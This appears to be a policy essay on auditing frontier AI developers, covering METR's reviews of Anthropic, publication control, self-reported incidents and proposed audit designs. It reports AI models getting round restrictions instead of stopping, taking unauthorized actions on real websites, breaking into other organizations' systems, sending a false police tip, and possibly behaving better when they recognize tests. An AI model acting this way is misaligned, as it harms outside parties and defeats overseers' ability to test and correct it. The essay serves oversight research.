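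Anthropic's internal version included examples that the company withheld from the public. Those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Redactions in audit reports could likewise leave Illinois officials overconfident, even if every published sentence is accurate.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication check.

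METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed the argument that relied on the staff survey. It agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, than for earlier reviews. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The better access may explain this disagreement, though the earlier reviews covered different arguments or older models.

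All three reviews endorsed Anthropic's overall conclusion but disputed part of the argument for it. An auditor limited to answering yes or no on whether the risk was low would have said yes each time, and readers would have missed most of what METR learned.

### Who controls what evaluators publish?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

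The companies worried that published findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working in their offices might take secrets to a rival. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work and banning evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Such a ban would protect secrets, but it would make evaluators more dependent on a single company and less able to compare developers.

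*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

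A week later, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to an article on a Japanese news site (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

Anthropic had no veto, and METR was free to share its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and which of its conclusions relied on the redacted evidence.

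Findings that embarrass a developer can still become public under these terms. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before, even though Amodei had called for a slowdown.

The conflict over secrets is hard to avoid because the same fact can matter to both rivals and evaluators. If a developer discovered a training method that doubled its rate of progress, a competitor would want to copy it, and an evaluator would need to know about it to judge how soon the next model might become dangerous. A regulator bound by confidentiality could read the evidence without publishing it, but state laws on frontier AI currently give no US regulator the right to see such material.

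Secrecy also makes evaluations harder to improve. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, argues in a personal essay that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Other researchers can't check an evaluator's judgment or use it to develop better methods if they never see the evidence behind it.

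### What Anthropic reported about itself

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

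In July, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Without Anthropic's disclosure, the police would probably never have learned that an AI model had sent the tip. The main advantage of self-reporting is that the company can search records nobody else can. But it can only report problems it notices, and an earlier set of incidents shows how easily it can miss one.

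On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into other organizations' computer systems three times. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet during hacking tests that were supposed to be simulations. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find these incidents, but it missed another set of transcripts from models with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found that set in August while collecting material for METR, and it included a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

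The fourth incident therefore went unreported for at least seven months. Anthropic found it while preparing for outside scrutiny, so METR's review was useful without METR having to detect anything itself. Anthropic then first scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other case as serious. Few regulators could run a search that large, but they could test one by planting known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search found.

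A company also chooses how to explain what it reports. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of the misconfiguration, not evidence of misaligned goals. According to a critic's list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), it later walked this back. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its security but also two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

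The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran its own hacking test of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute published its report on 4 August, and Anthropic published its own analysis 11 weeks later (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). Because the institute had run the test, it had the transcripts and did not need to wait for a company to search its records. But it could not have found the false police tip, which came from Anthropic's own use of its models.

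## Which audit designs does the evidence support for frontier AI?

Outside evaluators have learned a lot about frontier developers, but nobody has run an experiment on who should hire those evaluators, pay them or check their work. Lawmakers have to rely on evidence from pollution control, accounting and tax, some of which applies poorly to frontier AI.

Finding the covered companies should be easy, unlike in New York City. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. An Illinois official could probably check for missing audits in an afternoon.

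In Gujarat, researchers could measure the pollution six months after the last audit. It will be much harder to tell whether frontier AI audits work, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose each of five developers had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, which would be alarmingly high. A decade without one would still be 61 percent likely, so it would be poor evidence that audits had made anyone safer.

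A safety test is the closest thing AI has to a pollution reading, such as the level of zinc in wastewater. Others can repeat a safety test later because a developer can store an exact copy of the model, whereas last month's wastewater is gone. But a zinc reading measures the harmful substance itself, while a safety test measures only how a model behaves during the test, and the model may behave differently elsewhere.

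Expertise is also scarcer than in pollution control. Most people who understand frontier models work for the developers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organizations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI safety had only a few hundred full-time staff in total.

### Four levels of assurance

A government first has to decide how much it wants an audit to prove. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor accepts without checking. Their cost estimates are very rough, and their dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment.

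| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor assumes | What a reader can conclude | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements are largely true | The auditor found no glaring problem in one system | Now |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | The areas sampled are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | The company followed its procedures in those areas | Early to mid-2026 |
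| 3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company's main claims are very likely true | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | The company kept its commitments even if it tried to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

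A level 1 auditor would query the model, read documents and interview a few key staff, and would probably not notice that the developer had allowed three days of biological weapons testing instead of the two weeks it promised. A level 2 auditor would also examine samples of test logs and decision records, and could find the shortened test if it fell within the sample. A level 3 auditor could examine any decision and would review major ones as the company made them.

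An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who finds the main public product well controlled but never sees a riskier system used internally. An audit of OpenAI's released products would have missed the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Developers change their systems constantly, so an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within weeks. The proposed solution is a certificate that lapses when the company makes an important change. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois has no such mechanism.

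Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from such a rule. But they concede that a level 1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

### The designs compared

The table gives the best evidence for each design and the main difficulty in applying it to frontier AI.

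| Design | Best evidence | Strength | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning auditors or paying them from a pool | Gujarat's audit experiment | Moderate, because several things changed at once | There are few qualified auditors |
| Repeating a random sample of tests | Gujarat's backchecks and Danish tax audits | Moderate | Results vary, and some tests are expensive |
| Inspecting and sanctioning auditors | American accounting inspections | Moderate | Governments can weaken the inspectors |
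| Sending full reports to the regulator | METR's reading of Anthropic's unredacted report | Weak | Secrets may leak |
| Guaranteed access and freedom to publish | METR's reviews and the OpenAI investigation | Weak, because these are single cases | Rivals want the same facts |
| Whistleblower protection | Surveys of underpaid workers | Weak | Colleagues can guess who complained |
| Checking incident reports against other data | Satellite checks on Chinese power plants | Strong for pollution, untested for AI | Little independent data exists |
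| Fees that fund government experts | No direct test | Very weak | An agency may not use its experts |

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from the company, since the same audit firms reported more honestly when the client could not replace them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits paid for partly by an industry fee. But the fee would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked scrutiny could presumably stay out.

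Central payment would also fix a problem specific to small industries, where auditors depend on a few clients. In other fields, a client typically threatens an auditor's independence once it pays 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's fees. An auditor that worked equally for five frontier developers and nobody else would get 20 percent of its fees from each. If a pool paid the auditor instead, no single developer could cut off that income.

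Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulator-run pools and industry levies as possible ways to pay for audits. Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But Brundage and colleagues endorse none of the three because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

Besides money, a developer can offer an auditor a job or future access. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes AEF-1, an independence standard from a forum of evaluation groups that includes METR. He objects that its employment check misses pending job offers and past consulting work, and that the standard can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. An assigned auditor might still hope for a job at the developer, much as China's centrally paid monitoring firms wanted contracts from the cities they monitored.

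A long ban on moving between auditors and developers would help keep auditors independent but shrink an already small pool of qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of developers do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no stake in the company.

Frontier developers are probably complicated enough to justify the longer audit assignments that the Gujarat researchers suggested, although longer assignments give auditors and developers more time to become friendly.

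### Rerunning a fifth of the safety tests

Suppose a developer reports 50 safety test results a year, and its auditor signs them off. An official body then picks ten of the results (20 percent) at random and reruns those tests on stored copies of the models.

If one of the 50 results is false, the chance that it is among the ten is 20 percent. If five are false, the chance that the official body misses all of them is

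(40/50) × (39/49) × (38/48) × (37/47) × (36/46) ≈ 0.31.

The first false result has a 40 in 50 chance of falling outside the sample. If it does, the second has a 39 in 49 chance, and so on for all five. The chance of catching at least one is therefore about 69 percent.

A developer that often falsifies results will probably get caught, but one that falsifies a single important result probably won't. If falsifying that result earned the developer $30 million, the penalty would have to exceed $150 million to make cheating unprofitable. The maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million, so nearly all the deterrence would have to come from damage to the developer's reputation.

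These figures are correct only if a rerun always exposes a false result and never casts doubt on an honest one. But a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a rerun exposes only half of false results, the chance of detection falls to 10 percent for one false result and 42 percent for five. And if an honest result has a 5 percent chance of looking wrong, ten reruns of honest results have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The official body would need to repeat a suspicious test several times before accusing anyone.

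The calculations also leave out problems that don't involve a false result. In the shortened weapons test, the specialists truthfully reported what they found in three days, and another three-day test would probably produce the same findings. A full two-week test might find a danger they had missed, but proving that the developer had broken its promise would require the developer's records. If the model recognizes tests and behaves better in them, a rerun will be as misleading as the original test.

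Cost also limits reruns. If a rerun costs $100,000 on average, ten reruns a year at each of five developers would cost $5 million, half the annual budget of the US government's testing center. Automated tests are presumably much cheaper to rerun than tests that need biologists for two weeks.

The law would also have to make developers keep their models in working order, because nobody can rerun a test on a deactivated model like OpenAI's prototype.

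Even so, this seems to be one of the best designs available. It doesn't require anyone to decide how safe is safe enough, and a developer has some reason to be careful with all 50 tests if it doesn't know which ten the official body will choose.

### Who checks the auditors?

PCAOB inspections seem to have improved American accounting audits even though clients still pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit to set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work and revoke the accreditation of bad ones. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access, which goes further than the PCAOB's practice of reading working papers.

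The PCAOB's recent budget and staff cuts show how a government can weaken an audit oversight body without repealing any law. Brundage and colleagues would protect the one they propose by drawing funds from several sources and letting several governments appoint its board. This might work, but the United States would have to give foreign governments some influence over the auditors of its most valuable technology companies.

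Sanctions are also less credible when there are few auditors. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, disqualifying one would leave the other two with all the work, so a regulator would probably prefer to fine the firm or suspend the staff responsible. Very heavy penalties could also lead small auditors to refuse the riskiest clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow established practices, provided that someone remains liable for any harm.

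### Full reports, access and publication

In Illinois, developers decide what officials may read in their audit reports. Khan found the same weakness in OpenAI's federal proposal. Auditors would check whether a developer followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete. She recommends that developers file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator, and that someone have the authority to settle disputes over redactions.

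There is little direct evidence that giving regulators unredacted material would improve compliance, though METR's review of Anthropic's unredacted report suggests that redactions can matter. Developers may object that a government office could leak their secrets or that staff will speak less freely to auditors. The regulator could limit the first risk by reading the most sensitive material at the company, but it would still need its own notes to check an auditor's conclusions.

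To give auditors access to confidential information, Brundage and colleagues borrow methods from company mergers, where a separate team examines secrets in a sealed data room and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. A developer could also give auditors monitored computers. The auditors' tests need protection too, because a developer that saw them could train its next model to pass. One system that protects both the developer's secrets and the auditors' tests has been tested with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

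A right of access also needs a consequence for refusal. A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence can say so in the audit opinion. An AI auditor could do the same, so readers would know that the developer had withheld something.

Evaluators who depend on a developer's permission may soften their findings. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a forum post from Redwood Research, says that losing official relationships with developers wouldn't threaten the group's survival. An organization whose main business is testing unreleased models might not survive the same loss. A legal right to publish conclusions, with a regulator deciding what must stay secret, would therefore help most where the evaluator has no other work.

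Researchers who test models without an invitation need protection, because a developer might otherwise close their accounts if they break its terms of service to test a safeguard. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* notes that software security has reporting channels, legal protections and rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and that general-purpose AI doesn't yet have an equivalent.

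### Employees and independent data

Legal protection alone probably won't persuade many employees to report a breach, since few underpaid workers complain to the government. Brundage and colleagues propose rewards for whistleblowers at the highest assurance levels. If Illinois paid whistleblowers a tenth of the fine, they would receive at most $100,000 for a first violation, which may be poor compensation for losing a job at a frontier developer. A larger reward might attract weak accusations, though an auditor with access to test records could dismiss most of them fairly quickly.

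Independent data proved very effective against false pollution reports, but AI has no equivalent of satellite monitoring. The closest substitute may be records of computing power. Suppose cloud companies supplied a developer with 100 units in a year, and the developer's records of training and testing account for 85. The missing 15 might reflect sloppy bookkeeping or a model the auditor never saw. Brundage and colleagues think such accounting could expose hidden training but warn that it is technically difficult.

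Victims are another source of evidence. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had their own records of what AI agents did to them, and a regulator could compare such records with developers' incident reports. SB 53 requires California's emergency office to review reports from developers but only permits it to review reports from the public, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Reviewing both would cost little. But victims' records don't cover incidents that stay inside a developer's systems.

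The comparison also requires a clear rule on what developers must report. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

### Paying for government experts

Nearly all these designs need officials who can read a technical report and recognize when something is wrong. Khan gives the example of OpenAI's proposal, which would require a government evaluation before a developer released a model but let the developer release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would miss deadlines and let models through unexamined.

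Khan suggests that because there are so few developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of auditors. That is plausible, but the government would have to compete with the developers for staff. A 0.1 percent levy on one company's $10 billion in revenue would raise $10 million, as much as the US testing center's entire annual budget. The European think tank interface wants governments to fund a private market and also expand their own testing.

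An agency funded by industry fees may become reluctant to offend the industry. Compulsory fees set by a formula reduce this risk, because a developer can't withhold them when it dislikes a finding. But funding doesn't guarantee that an agency will look for violations. New York City's consumer agency made little use of the technical help it already had.

### The case against mandatory audits

Some critics think audits are premature. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a newspaper column, says the law "describes a profession that does not exist". Khan adds that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control over a model, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more powerful AI. She especially worries that Congress will override state laws before a federal system can function.

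The shortage of auditors is serious, but its size depends on what the law requires. If a level 2 audit occupied 15 people for six months, auditing five developers once a year would take the equivalent of about 38 full-time staff. A few hundred specialists could manage that, though many already have other work. They could not provide constant, high-assurance oversight of every developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics to fill some of the gap.

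The lack of standards matters more for some questions than others. An auditor doesn't need a settled science of AI risk to check whether specialists had two weeks for a test, but the FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits against catastrophic risk would need one. Lawmakers could reasonably start by having auditors check whether developers kept their promises.

BSA (2024), the software companies' trade association, also objects that outside audits cost small companies more than internal assessments do, and that an auditor with poor security might leak trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, accepts outside assessment as a complement to internal work "where appropriate" (*FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments*, 2025).

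Cost is a weak objection to mandatory audits at the thresholds in current laws. A $1 million audit is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois would require to have one. Audits could still become what Khan calls a tollbooth for startups if lawmakers lowered the threshold or demanded continuous monitoring. Leaks are a stronger objection, since a stolen model could harm the public as well as its developer. That risk is a good reason for strict security rules, but the companies already accept similar risks when they invite outside evaluators.

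Others would rely on transparency and lawsuits. If a developer must publish its safety practices, rivals, journalists and researchers can criticize them, and the threat of damages gives the developer a reason to be careful whether or not an auditor visits. Khan thinks liability for severe harm would give the other duties in OpenAI's proposal real consequences.

Neither remedy would expose the shortened weapons test before it caused harm. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, argues that without outside verification, California will probably enforce its transparency law only against egregious violations. Lawsuits come after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. Liability and audits work better together, because an audit creates evidence that a court can use.

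The objection that weak audits give false comfort is harder to answer. A customer who reads that a developer has "substantially complied" may not realize that the auditor took most of the developer's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues would require every report to state its assurance level and what the auditor didn't examine. That would help careful readers, but many people will see only a headline that the developer passed. An audit that the developer pays for and nobody rechecks could be worse than no audit if it persuades legislators that they have dealt with the problem.

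### Advice to California

California's SB 53 included third-party assessments as of July 2025, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law doesn't require annual audits. It follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which developers design their own precautions and disclose evidence that the government can check.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later laws. They recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating AI, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the risks of recursive self-improvement. They also think the state's approach will be influenced for years by early decisions, such as how much detail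 to require in safety frameworks. That detail matters for audits because a vague framework would give an auditor little to test.

The Carnegie report's contributor list shows how small this field is. By the time the report appeared, one author had moved to Anthropic, another to California's emergency office, and one adviser to OpenAI.

Eight days later, the state government went further with a new report. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that California set baseline standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The recommendations would also let the state order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. If adopted, state standards would fix a weakness of the Illinois law, which lets each developer write the promises that its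 auditor checks.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It says New York City's hiring-software law, for example, was too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

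Honest auditors are not enough to avoid those failures. Illinois's focus on catastrophes directs scarce experts to the worst dangers but leaves out more common harms. Brundage and colleagues think audits should also cover problems such as AI addiction and chatbots that facilitate self-harm, which the California and New York frontier laws don't address. A broader audit would need psychologists as well as security experts, and its auditors would have less time to assess the risk of biological weapons.
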